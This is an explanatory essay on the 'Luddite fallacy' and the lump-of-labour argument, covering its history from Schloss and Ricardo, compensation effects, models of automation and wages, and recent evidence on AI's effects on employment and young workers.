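# The "Luddite fallacy" and the neo-Luddite reply

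## What the Luddite fallacy is and what it claims to refute

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machinery in organised raids between 1811 and 1816. The raids began among framework knitters in Nottinghamshire and spread to wool finishers in Yorkshire and weavers in Lancashire. The Luddites took their name from Ned Ludd, an apprentice who, according to legend, smashed two knitting frames in 1779. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812, the government deployed some 12,000 troops, and the courts hanged some Luddites and transported others. Their grievances were largely about pay, working conditions and the quality of goods, but they are remembered for breaking machines. "Luddite" came to mean anyone who opposes new technology, and economists borrowed the name for a mistake about jobs.

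The Luddite fallacy is the belief that labour-saving technology causes lasting unemployment across the whole economy. A typical use comes from the biographer Walter Isaacson, in *New Luddite Fears Are Misplaced*. He argues that people who lament the loss of checkout clerks and meter readers presume that there is "only a set amount of goods and services people want", and therefore that more efficient production must leave less work to do. He replies that productivity makes people richer, richer people buy more, and the extra demand creates jobs, some in fields nobody has yet imagined.

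The premise Isaacson attacks is close to the lump-of-labour fallacy, an older term for the mistaken assumption that an economy has a fixed amount of work to be shared out. Writers often use that term interchangeably with "Luddite fallacy", but the Luddite fallacy is a conclusion, which people can reach without the lump-of-labour premise. Much of the argument is about whether critics of technology have done so. Those critics include the neo-Luddites, present-day writers and activists who claim the Luddites as a model for resisting harmful uses of technology.

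Technological unemployment is unemployment that arises because technology removes jobs faster than new ones appear. Küsters and Schneider (2025) examined 153 articles that mention the term in twelve major economics journals. Their paper, *What is Technological Unemployment*, found most definitions brief and imprecise, especially about scale and duration. Suppose a machine puts everyone in one occupation out of work, and they find other jobs two years later. An economist who counts occupations will see technological unemployment, while one who looks only at the national unemployment rate or only at permanent effects will see none in the same data. The paper also found "a surprising consensus" in these articles that technological change may cause unemployment. Economists who doubt the idea may seldom write about it, so the sample probably leans towards those who take it seriously. Even so,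 the word "fallacy" overstates how settled the profession has been. David Ricardo, the leading English economist of his day, had already changed his mind and agreed with the workers on this question in 1821.

Three further terms help distinguish the number of jobs from what they pay. Labour demand is the amount of work employers want to buy at each wage. The wage bill is the wage multiplied by the amount of work bought, and the labour share is the wage bill divided by total income. If an economy earns 100 and pays 60 of it to workers, the labour share is 60%. If a new technology raises income to 120 while the wage bill stays at 60, the share falls to 50%, even if nobody loses a job or takes a pay cut.

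### Where the lump of labour came from

The phrase "lump of labour" appeared in an 1891 article on piece-work, the payment of workers by output instead of by time. Its author was David Schloss, a wage investigator who compiled reports for the British Board of Trade. Reference works commonly trace the lump-of-labour charge instead to the campaign for shorter working hours, which was at its height when the article appeared. In their account, the charge was a reply to people who thought an eight-hour day would spread work among more people.

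The argument reappears in Schloss's *Methods of Industrial Remuneration* (third edition, 1898). Many workers disliked piece-work, and Schloss thought several of their reasons were sound. It could exhaust them, it encouraged shoddy work, and employers had a habit of "nibbling", or trimming the rate once the men began to earn well. But he thought one reason was bad. A dockyard worker who made washers told a visitor that piece-work had roughly doubled his output and that he knew this was wrong, because he was "taking away the work of another man". Schloss called the belief behind this remark "the theory of the Lump of Labour", which holds that there is "a certain fixed amount of work to be done" and that each man should therefore hold back so that the work is spread over more people. He objected that the amount of work depends on the conditions under which people do it, particularly how efficient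 they are.

Schloss expressly treated the length of the working day as a separate matter, and he thought a reduction to eight hours highly desirable. He wrote that objecting to a man's best effort is just like objecting to his use of the best tools, and that anyone who reasoned this way consistently would give up the steam plough for the iron plough, then the wooden one, and finally scratch the ground with his fingers.

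The link with shorter hours came later. Tom Walker has spent decades on the history of the phrase. *LOMPIGHEID* (2018), a post on the economics blog Angry Bear, describes him as a union shop steward, not an academic. His chapter *The "Lump-of-Labor" Case Against Work-Sharing* (2000) traces the change through John Rae's *Eight Hours for Work* (1894). Rae supported the eight-hour day because he expected it to make industry more efficient, but he denied that it would cure unemployment, since the same workers would do the same work in less time. Rae did not use Schloss's phrase. Employers' associations and newspaper editorialists took up his conclusion in the early 1900s, and two long-lived textbooks, Raymond Bye's from the 1920s and Paul Samuelson's from after the Second World War, taught students to refute the fallacy.

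Its application to machines is older than the phrase. Walker, in *Facts or Fallacies Part III*, describes an 1831 tract, *The Results of Machinery*, meant to correct the supposed error of workers who broke knitting frames. Its anonymous author argued that more production gives people the means to buy more, so demand has no limit. The tract was franker than most later versions about the short term, conceding that a glut of labourers would push wages down and advising them to leave the market rather than combine for higher pay.

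### Did anyone believe it?

Walker's main complaint is that economists attribute to their opponents an assumption the opponents never made. *Why economists dislike a lump of labor* (Walker 2007) calls the authenticity of the charge questionable and the explanations of it inconsistent. The earlier chapter has the details. Three economics dictionaries give the same definition of the fallacy, belief in a fixed amount of work, but different explanations of what is wrong with it. According to one, the believer forgets that labour demand depends on wages; according to another, he underrates macroeconomic policy; and according to the third, he overlooks new wants and new industries. None of them cites anyone who held the belief. Jennifer Hunt, an economist who studied cuts in German working hours, opened a 1996 paper by attributing the idea to "a wide-spread popular belief", also without a citation.

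Walker, who blogs as Sandwichman, wrote in 2018 that he had read a whole volume of the Luddites' writings without finding the idea, and he offered $100 for each verified statement of it by a Luddite. He has also disagreed with David Autor, an MIT economist, who summarised the profession's case against the Luddites as rejecting the assumption that there is only a finite amount of work to do. Walker replied that the work people might conceivably do could be infinite, but the labour they can perform in any given period is finite, and only a fraction of it can be paid employment.

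Economists answer that people rarely state their premises. James McCleary, who had sat on the labour committee of the US Congress, wrote in 1912 that the error was "rarely if ever put into words" but underlay many of the appeals he had heard from union leaders. Lawrence Katz, commenting on Hunt's later work in 1998, likewise held that most advocates of shorter hours implicitly assume a fixed level of output. Walker replies with a test that seems fair, which is that a critic may attribute an unstated premise to someone only if their argument needs it. For example, the complaint that older people who stay at work keep jobs from the young needs the premise of a fixed amount of work if it means that every such person keeps a young person out of a job, but not if it means that some do.

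By that test, arguments for shorter hours can avoid the charge, and Walker sketches one that does. It rests on the economist Sydney Chapman's 1909 theory that long hours tire workers and a shorter day raises their hourly output. Using older estimates of the most productive working week, Walker calculates that a 10% cut in hours, from 42 to 37.8 a week, would reduce each worker's output by only 5.6%. Keeping total output constant would then take 5.9% more full-time workers. This last step holds output constant, which is the assumption Katz complained of, but Walker uses it as a benchmark and expects lower unit costs to raise demand further. The calculation may be optimistic, but it does not depend on a belief that output cannot change.

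Walker goes too far in *as common as ditchwater* (2016), a post on the blog EconoSpeak, when he calls the theory "strictly Schloss's fiction", a class caricature of working people. Schloss had evidence. He quoted a rule in which the Bradford labourers' union warned that men who did double work left "a great portion of good members out of employment all the year round". He also quoted a member of the London Trades Council who said in 1892, of a strike at a furniture-polishing works, that abolishing piece-work there would employ a third more hands. This reasoning assumes that the amount of work is fixed. Walker grants elsewhere that people sometimes commit the fallacy, though he thinks it rare.

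Still, these witnesses were talking about one workplace or one trade. A workshop with a given stock of orders has a roughly fixed amount of work for the next few months, and a man who works twice as fast leaves less for the others. The mistake is to extend this to a whole economy over many years, and Schloss's quotations do not show the men doing that. They also had motives that did not depend on a theory of the economy. Schloss pointed out that unemployed members drained union funds and might be driven to accept worse terms, which pulled down wages for everyone. The economist Philip Wicksteed, in *The Common Sense of Political Economy*, identified another motive, self-interest, since each group of workers gains if society is rich in everything except what that group supplies.

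### Four claims under one label

The charge of fallacy causes most confusion when people aim it at several different claims at once:

- The economy contains a fixed amount of work.
- Technology lowers total employment for good.
- Technology lowers some workers' pay for good.
- Technology shifts control over work from workers to employers.

Pointing out that work is not fixed disposes of the claim about a fixed amount. It does not directly touch the others.

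The inference people most often make without noticing is that because the amount of work is not fixed, there will be enough of it. Suppose machines remove R jobs, and the cheaper goods and higher incomes that follow create N new ones. Total employment changes by N − R. If the amount of work were fixed, N would be zero, so any new job refutes the lump of labour. To refute the prediction of lasting unemployment, N must reach at least R within some stated time. If R is 100 and N is 40, the amount of work can clearly grow, but 60 people are left without jobs. Walker makes the same point about the supply of workers, that more people in the labour force will create more jobs, but not necessarily as many jobs as there are people.

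Another argument appeals to history and bears more directly on total employment. Isaacson reasons that if new technologies reduced the number of jobs, everyone would be out of work by now. This is good evidence against a general rule that machines reduce employment, but weaker evidence about any particular machine, and it does not show what happened to the people who lost their jobs.

Evidence about employment does not settle claims about pay, because a weaver who loses his trade and becomes a labourer at half the wage counts as employed before and after. It does not settle claims about control either, since an employer may use a machine to set the pace of work, or to replace a trained man with an apprentice, while the payroll grows. The claims are connected, as Schloss's remark about unemployed men and wages suggests, but refuting one does not refute the others.

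### The charge against fears of AI

In May 2026 David George, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), made the same charge against people who expect AI to create a "permanent underclass". In a16z's *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, he called their story "the 'lump-of-labor' fallacy, with updated branding". Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in the Fortune article *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’* that the firm has billions invested in AI, but added that this conflict of interest does not make the argument wrong.

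George moves quickly from the premise that human wants are not fixed to the conclusion that productivity gains should increase the demand for labour. He allows that demand for some things is limited, since few households want a third car, but says that the pessimists must then believe demand for thinking has reached its limit too. They need not believe that, because people could want ever more thinking done and machines could supply it more cheaply than people can. Lichtenberg quotes the economist Anton Korinek, who expects that if the quest for artificial general intelligence succeeds, "labor itself becomes optional for the economy". Korinek may be wrong about what AI will be able to do, but his prediction does not depend on a lump of labour.

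George's argument about pay has a similar gap. An underclass could form even if everybody worked, so a reply about the number of jobs does not address that fear. He does offer the case of American travel agents. Agency payrolls have halved since the turn of the century, while average weekly earnings at the agencies rose from 87% of the overall average to 99%. But those earnings cover only the agents who stayed. For those who left, George cites the share of the whole population in work, which is about what it was in 2000 after adjusting for ageing. That figure makes it unlikely that mass unemployment among former agents mattered nationally, but it does not measure what their next jobs paid.

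Others who invoke the fallacy draw a more cautious conclusion. The Reuters column *Policy bazooka could fend off jobless AI world* likens the stock market's panic about AI and jobs to the lump of labour fallacy "taught in high school economics", but warns that fiscal and monetary policy may respond too slowly to short-term disruption. Paul Krugman has cited the fallacy in columns that Walker has spent years disputing. According to *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (Basharzad, 2026), Krugman signed a 2026 letter on AI titled "We Must Act Now".

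## How an economy can replace the jobs that machines remove

If new machinery quadruples the number of stockings each worker can make, but the public wants only twice as many as before, a trade that employed 100 people now needs 50, and the other 50 must find work elsewhere. Ricardo used these proportions in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* to explain why he had long thought machinery harmless to workers. He reasoned that the capital that had paid the 50 would still exist, and that its owners, wanting a profit, would hire people to make something else. He did not expect them to run out of things to make, since he agreed with Adam Smith that people's desire for conveniences has no obvious limit.

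The argument also works through prices. Suppose wages are the only cost of making stockings, customers used to spend £100 a week on them, and competition makes producers pass the whole saving on to customers. The price falls to a quarter, people buy twice as many, and their spending on stockings drops to £50. That leaves them £50 for other things. If they spend it at once on goods that take as much labour per pound as stockings used to, it pays for exactly 50 jobs.

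A labour-saving innovation can lead, through market processes, to new demand for workers elsewhere. Economists call this a compensation effect. In *New Technologies and Employment*, Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz (2025) review four such effects for innovations that make existing goods with less labour, and a fifth that comes from new products. They conclude that compensation always operates, but that nobody can assume in advance that it will re-employ every displaced worker.

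### The compensation effects

Engineering firms may hire workers to build the machines as the stocking trade lays workers off. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz give three reasons to expect little from this. First, a manufacturer buys a machine to save money, so the labour used to build it must cost less than the labour it displaces. Second, machine-makers adopt labour-saving methods too. Third, firms mostly buy new machines when they scrap old ones, and those orders only replace ones that the machine-makers would probably have had anyway.

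Lower prices can replace more of the lost jobs, provided firms compete. If a few large firms dominate a market, they can keep much of the saving instead of cutting prices. Customers must also promptly spend the money they save, and people who fear bad times put off spending. Delays can cause lasting unemployment because innovation continues while the economy catches up. If machines displace 100 people every month and each of them takes six months to find work, 600 people are unemployed at any given time, although nobody stays unemployed for good.

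Savings that firms do not pass on to customers become profit, which creates jobs if firms invest it. To make up for the lost work, firms would have to invest all of that profit promptly in projects that need workers. Pessimistic firms delay investing, and firms that invest in more automation hire few people. The same pound cannot both lower prices and fund investment, so it would be a mistake to count the full savings towards each.

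The unemployed may also compete for jobs until wages fall enough for employers to return to methods that use more labour. But such methods may no longer exist, or may be so inferior that no plausible wage would make them worthwhile. Keynes's followers also object that lower wages reduce spending, so employers expect fewer sales and do not hire. Where the process does restore the number of jobs, it does so by lowering wages.

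New products are the most reliable source of jobs, and even Marx, a severe critic of the optimistic view, conceded that they create work. But they also displace old products, as smartphones displaced cameras, music players and fax machines, and they differ greatly in how much labour they need. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz judge that the car created far more work than the home computer or, so far, AI. An innovation can also be a new product for the firm that sells it and a labour-saving process for the firm that buys it. For example, an AI company hires data scientists to write a program, and a bank that installs the program needs fewer clerks.

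The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have since grouped most of these processes under new names, chiefly the productivity effect, which works through cheaper production, and the reinstatement effect, which works through new tasks for people. These effects depend on much the same conditions as the processes described above.

### Ricardo changes his mind

In 1821 Ricardo withdrew his earlier argument in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of his book. He still thought machinery was good for landlords and capitalists, but now held that it was "often very injurious" to workers. He wrote that he had wrongly assumed that whatever raises a country's net income must also raise its gross income. Net income goes to landlords and capitalists, while gross income is everything the country produces, including what its workers consume. Ricardo held that employment depends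 on gross income.

His example is a capitalist who both farms and manufactures necessities. The man has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 in food and other necessities that support his workers for the year. They produce £15,000 worth of goods. He consumes £2,000 of this, a 10% profit on his £20,000, and starts again with £13,000. One year he has half his men build a machine.

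| | Before | Year he builds the machine | Each year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Machinery produced | none | £7,500 | none |
| Capitalist's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

At the end of that year he has a machine worth £7,500 but only half the usual stock of goods. After he takes his £2,000 profit, he has £5,500 left for wages. His capital is still worth £20,000, but much more of it is now machinery, and he has to dismiss nearly three in five of his workers. From then on the machine and the remaining workers produce £7,500 a year, enough to replace the £5,500 and give him the same profit, so he has no reason to mind that total output has halved.

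Ricardo anticipated the objection that people would want as much cloth as before, so somebody would have to make it. He asked who would buy it. Farmers had traded corn to the clothier for cloth, and the clothier had passed the corn on to his workmen. With fewer workmen to feed, the clothier would no longer want the corn, and the farmers could no longer get cloth by growing it. They would have to move their capital into making cloth themselves, and the country would produce less food to support labour. Ricardo concluded that the workers' opinion of machinery "is not founded on prejudice and error".

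The example depends heavily on how the capitalist funds the machine. He builds it by taking men away from producing the goods that support labour. Had he used new savings instead, the wage fund would have stayed at £13,000. Ricardo acknowledged that he had supposed a sudden discovery to make the principle clear, and that real inventions arrive gradually and mostly affect how people invest newly saved capital. He also expected machinery to make goods cheaper, which would let capitalists save more out of the same profit. He thought these yearly savings would soon create a fund larger than the income originally lost. Demand for labour would then recover, though he expected it to grow more slowly than capital from then on.

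He also did not want governments to hold machinery back, because capital that could not earn the best return at home would go abroad. He argued that machinery slows the growth of demand for labour at home, but capital that leaves the country employs nobody there.

In a shorter example from the same chapter, workers lose their jobs without any fall in output. A farmer who employs 100 men finds that his land yields more if he feeds horses with the food of 50 of them. His profit can rise too, even though he needs fewer men. The 50 get work elsewhere only if his income rises enough to pay for them as well as the horses. This example is closer to modern worries about AI than the more famous one, since few people expect AI to reduce what an economy can produce.

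### The AI Layoff Trap

Workers are also customers, and *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a model based on that fact. In the model, N identical firms sell to a market that includes their own workers. Each firm decides what fraction of its tasks to automate with AI, and each automated task eliminates one worker's job.

In the main illustration, AI does a task for 30% of the wage. If the wage is 100, the firm saves 70. The worker loses 100 but regains 30 through a new job or benefits, a net loss of 70. Workers spend half their income in this sector, so its sales fall by 35. The N firms in the sector share sales equally, so the firm that automated loses only 35/N in sales and its rivals lose the rest.

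Fitting AI into the work also costs money, and the cost rises as a firm moves on to harder tasks. If s is the saving per task (70), ℓ the lost sales (35), N the number of firms and k how steeply that cost rises, a firm that looks only to its own profit automates a fraction (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks. Firms choosing together to maximise their combined profit would automate (s − ℓ)/k. With very many firms, ℓ/N is close to zero, so each firm automates a fraction close to 70/k rather than 35/k, or about twice the jointly profitable share. With two firms, each automates one and a half times that share, and a monopolist, which bears the whole loss, automates exactly that share. These ratios hold only if firms stop short of automating everything. If AI is so easy to fit in that firms would automate every task whether they acted alone or together, the gap disappears.

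Foresight does not help the firms, because each one gains the same amount from automating a task whatever its rivals do. The result is starkest when AI costs nothing to install and saves only a little. Suppose a task costs 100 in wages or 80 with AI, so that automating it saves the firm 20, but the sector loses 35 in sales. One firm among many gains almost 20 from each task it automates, because the lost sales are spread across the sector. Once all the firms have automated, each is 15 per task worse off than if none had.

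In the baseline model, wages and the number of firms are fixed, AI produces exactly as much per task as a person, pricing is competitive, and owners spend none of their profits in the sector. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas then relax these assumptions. Falling wages and spending by owners narrow the gap without closing it, and letting new firms enter does not remove it. AI that produces more than a worker widens it, because each firm then automates to take sales from the others and these gains cancel out. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas discuss other forms of competition but do not model them formally.

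They assume one sector, one period and identical firms, and argue that these simplifications make the problem look smaller than it is. That is doubtful for the single-sector assumption. The displaced stocking-makers found work because customers spent their savings in other trades. A one-sector model leaves out the profits that owners spend elsewhere, which would be other firms' sales in a whole economy. Part of the loss would remain, since owners tend to save more of their income than workers do.

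The share of lost income that workers recover matters even more, and the model takes it as given. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, the result would reverse and firms would automate too little. The model therefore shows what competing firms will do if compensation is incomplete, but not that compensation fails. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect it to be incomplete because earlier research found that displaced workers suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. They accept that AI has not yet displaced people on the scale their argument needs. They suggest looking for profits that fall during mass layoffs, since cheaper production ordinarily raises profits.

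The proposed remedy is a tax on each automated task equal to the sales that rival firms lose because of it, or about 35% of the wage in the example. A universal basic income would support spending, but neither it nor a tax on profits would change each firm's incentive to automate. A voluntary agreement between firms would break down because each would gain by cheating.

This model has no central bank, and adding one could change the outcome considerably. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, describe a similar problem, in which automation moves income from workers, who spend most of what they earn, to capitalists, who save more. Without intervention, the economy can fall into a slump with high unemployment. If the central bank maintains full employment, the same automation produces a boom, led first by investment and later also by consumption. They see two obstacles.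 At first, full employment requires lower real wages, and because money wages adjust slowly, prices have to rise instead. Later, weak spending by workers may require interest rates below zero, which central banks can hardly deliver. They therefore suggest that governments also subsidise employment or cut taxes on labour.

### The long-run record

Past waves of mechanisation did not leave ever more people without work, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas themselves accept that displacement has largely corrected itself. Statistical tests for whole economies are surprisingly rare. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz describe one by Horst Feldmann, who used patents to measure innovation in 21 industrial countries from 1985 to 2009. He found that faster technological change raised unemployment only temporarily. This is evidence against the Luddite fallacy as economists define it, and against the idea that adjustment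 is painless. However, patents are a crude measure and do not separate labour-saving machines from new products.

Vivarelli's earlier study compared Italy and the United States from 1960 to 1988. Lower prices were the most effective form of compensation in both countries. In the United States, where more of the innovation was in new products, technological change was associated with higher employment overall. In Italy, compensation did not replace all the jobs that new processes removed. Two countries are a small sample, but the comparison suggests that the result depends on the kind of innovation and on the economy where it takes place.

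Studies of individual firms tend to find better results for employment. Most of those on robots find that firms which install them go on to employ more people. Studies of whole industries, however, have found job losses, particularly among low-skilled workers. Both findings can be true, because a firm with robots can cut its prices and take customers from firms without them, whose workers then lose their jobs. Economists call this business stealing, and its effects are left out of studies that cover only the firms with robots.

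### AI and the number of jobs

The most closely watched American figures on language models and employment come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at the same firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper ranks occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to language models and divides them into fifths. Between November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth. The paper reports no sign of widespread job losses.

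Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, and this gap has widened from 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. Employers have hired fewer young people into exposed jobs rather than dismissing them unusually often, so a count of layoffs would miss the change. The falls are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright. Young workers' employment does not show the same decline where people mainly use AI to help them with their work.

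Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right to call these facts descriptive. The gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9 when they allow for the share of graduates in each occupation. That may mean something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has hurt educated young workers. It may also mean that AI is best at what people learn in formal education, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Exposed occupations had also boomed early in the pandemic and were already declining relative to others before ChatGPT. But they were back at about their earlier relative position by late 2022, and the decline continued for more than three years after that.

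Other researchers blame remote work. Lambert and Schindler studied online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that the link between AI exposure and employment weakens considerably once they account for working from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that method as closely as they could with the payroll data and still found a link, so the different data may explain the disagreement. Rising interest rates look like a weaker explanation, since accounting for them leaves the gap almost unchanged.

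The payroll sample may not represent the country, because it leans towards large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024 it showed a gap of about 13 points between the most and least exposed young workers, while the Census Bureau's American Community Survey showed a gap of about 2, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services and differ most in education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may account for some of the difference. Some young people may also have found jobs at firms outside the sample, which would be an example of other jobs compensating for those lost. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

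The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, has looked for a much larger disturbance by measuring how the mix of occupations across the American labour market changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, its researchers reasoned that large-scale automation would leave fewer people in the occupations most at risk, but they found broad stability. The Lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). These findings do not contradict the payroll figures, because workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and the mix of occupations hardly changes if employers hire fewer juniors while keeping their experienced staff.

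Danish data give a better picture of who uses AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations and linked their answers to monthly administrative records up to December 2024. Most employers in these occupations had adopted chatbots in some form, and workers said the tools made them more productive. But comparing changes over time between groups showed no effect on earnings or recorded hours, for individual workers or for workplaces. Their estimates rule out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. Employers had reorganised tasks instead. The early end of the records cannot explain the whole difference from the American payroll figures, which already showed a sizeable gap in 2024. Averages over all workers could still hide a fall in the hiring of beginners.

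Two American papers from September 2026 appear to conflict on how new graduates are faring. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the national household survey behind the official unemployment rate. It finds that unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the conclusion. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compares graduates by how exposed their field of study is to AI, and reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points for the most exposed. A fall limited to certain subjects can disappear in an average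 over all graduates. The unemployment rate also misses graduates who settle for other work, and the Census Bureau paper attributes part of a 13% drop in the most exposed group's earnings to moves into lower-paying sectors.

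## How automation changes wages and labour's share of income

Automation can lower pay, or labour's share of income, even if every displaced worker finds another job. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed a model in 2018 in which either can happen. They used it in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) to explain why American pay had grown so slowly.

### The task model

Making and selling a shirt involves designing, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, transport and marketing, and either people or machines can do each task. The model arranges tasks on a scale from N−1 to N, with the tasks that suit people best at the top. Capital (machines and software) does the tasks up to a point I, and people do the rest. Automation raises I, while inventing new tasks that people do better than machines raises N. Because the scale always has a length of 1, some old tasks drop off the bottom when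 N rises.

In the simplest case, the labour share is N − I, the length of the range of tasks that people still perform, and the wage bill is that share times output. This case requires an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 1, so each task keeps a fixed share of total spending even when its relative cost changes. The formula is more complicated for other elasticities, but automation still lowers the labour share and new tasks still raise it.

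Suppose an economy produces 100 and people do 60% of the tasks:

| | N | I | Labour share | Output | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 100 | 60 |
| Machines take over 5% of tasks | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 100 | 55 |
| Output rises by 5% | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 105 | 57.75 |
| New tasks appear | 1.03 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 105 | 60.9 |

The drop in the wage bill from 60 to 55 is the displacement effect, the fall in labour demand when machines take over people's tasks. Cheaper production then raises output, which lifts the wage bill to 57.75. This productivity effect is too small here to restore the wage bill. Output would have to rise by about 9.1% (60 ÷ 0.55 = 109.1) to do that. New tasks then raise the wage bill to 60.9, which is the reinstatement effect. They would also raise output somewhat, but the table omits this. After all three effects, output is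 up 5% but the wage bill is up only 1.5%.

A smaller wage bill can mean fewer jobs, lower pay or both, and the model does not determine the mix. Anton Korinek argues in his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2025) that in the long run most of the fall comes through lower pay, because nearly all adults who can work have to accept whatever wage they can get. If the wage bill in the example falls to 57.75 and everyone stays employed, average pay falls by 3.75% and unemployment does not change.

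### So-so automation

The productivity effect depends on how much money the machine saves. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that workers have less to fear from "brilliant" technologies than from "so-so" ones, which displace people while barely lowering costs. Their example is automated customer service, which most people consider worse than the human representatives it replaced.

In the simplest version of the model, with fixed amounts of capital and labour, automating 1% of tasks raises output by roughly the natural logarithm of c, in per cent, where c is the cost of doing those tasks with people divided by the cost with machines. A machine that halves the cost raises output by about 0.7%. But the labour share falls from 0.60 to 0.59, a drop of 1.7%, so the wage bill shrinks by about 1%. The wage bill rises only if the machine does the work for less than about a fifth of what people cost.

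That test is hard to meet, but investment makes it easier. High returns encourage firms to add machines, which makes the remaining workers more productive. If investment continued until the return on capital fell back to its earlier level, any automation that cut costs would raise average wages, though labour's share of income would still be lower. A higher average can hide losses, because the workers whose tasks were automated may not be the ones who do the remaining tasks.

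Acemoglu and Restrepo expect automation to have better results where workers are scarce and expensive, since replacing them saves more money. This may be why automation seems to have gone better for workers in Germany, Japan and South Korea, whose workforces are ageing quickly, than in the United States. American tax law also subsidises equipment and taxes employment, so a firm can profit from a machine that is hardly more efficient than the person it replaces.

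### The American wage bill since 1947

American farming shows how the three effects can combine to raise demand for labour. Between about 1850 and 1870, horse-drawn reapers and harvesters helped cut labour's share of farm income from 33% to 17%. Total labour demand still rose, because production moved into industry, which paid more of its income to workers. Labour's share of industrial income also rose, from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890, as factories created new kinds of jobs.

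Acemoglu and Restrepo split the growth of the private-sector wage bill per capita after 1947 into its sources. Their data cover 43 industries up to 1987 and 61 afterwards.

| Per cent a year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the wage bill per person | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Productivity effect | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |

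Shifts between industries and changes in relative costs account for the small remainder. Before 1987, new tasks offset displacement almost exactly. Afterwards, displacement was faster and reinstatement slower, and the difference reduced labour demand by about 10% over thirty years. In manufacturing, displacement alone reduced it by about 30%.

Slower productivity growth explains roughly 0.9 of the 1.2 percentage points by which annual growth in the wage bill fell, and the changed balance of tasks explains about 0.3. So-so automation could be partly responsible for both, but the decomposition cannot establish that.

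Acemoglu and Restrepo's decomposition also measures automation only indirectly. They take the change in each industry's labour share, subtract what changes in wages and the cost of capital would explain, and treat the rest as a change in tasks. They count an unexplained fall as displacement and an unexplained rise as reinstatement. The falls were larger in industries with more robots and more routine jobs, and the rises were larger where new job titles were common, which supports this reading. But moving work abroad has a similar effect on the figures, and they acknowledge that firms' growing power over prices or wages could also be counted as a change in tasks.

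### Robots

Studies of industrial robots measure a particular technology, so they rely less on inference. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007 by how exposed their industries were to robots. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%, after allowing for the benefit that cheaper goods bring to other areas.

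Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels found less harm in *Robots at Work* (2018), which compares industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. Robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual productivity growth and did not significantly reduce total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of it fell. Much of the disagreement may arise because studies of places capture the business that local shops lose when a factory lays people off, which studies of industries largely miss. The countries studied also differ, and several in Graetz and Michaels's sample had the scarce, expensive labour that makes automation more productive.

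Wabenga Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, cites evidence that demand for the tasks people keep often holds steady or rises alongside automation. In his model, AI raises wages unless it can replace labour much more easily than standard estimates suggest. But those estimates come from earlier technology, and how easily AI can replace people is in dispute.

### Where new work comes from

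The reinstatement effect depends on a supply of new tasks, which David Autor has spent years measuring. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) report that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940. American statistical agencies did not recognise "web designer" as a job before 1990 or "data scientist" before 2018. The 60% figure shows that people are not left with an ever-shorter list of old jobs, but not that new work appeared as fast as old work vanished, or that it went to the people who had lost their jobs. Autor and Thompson write that displaced factory workers rarely became programmers.

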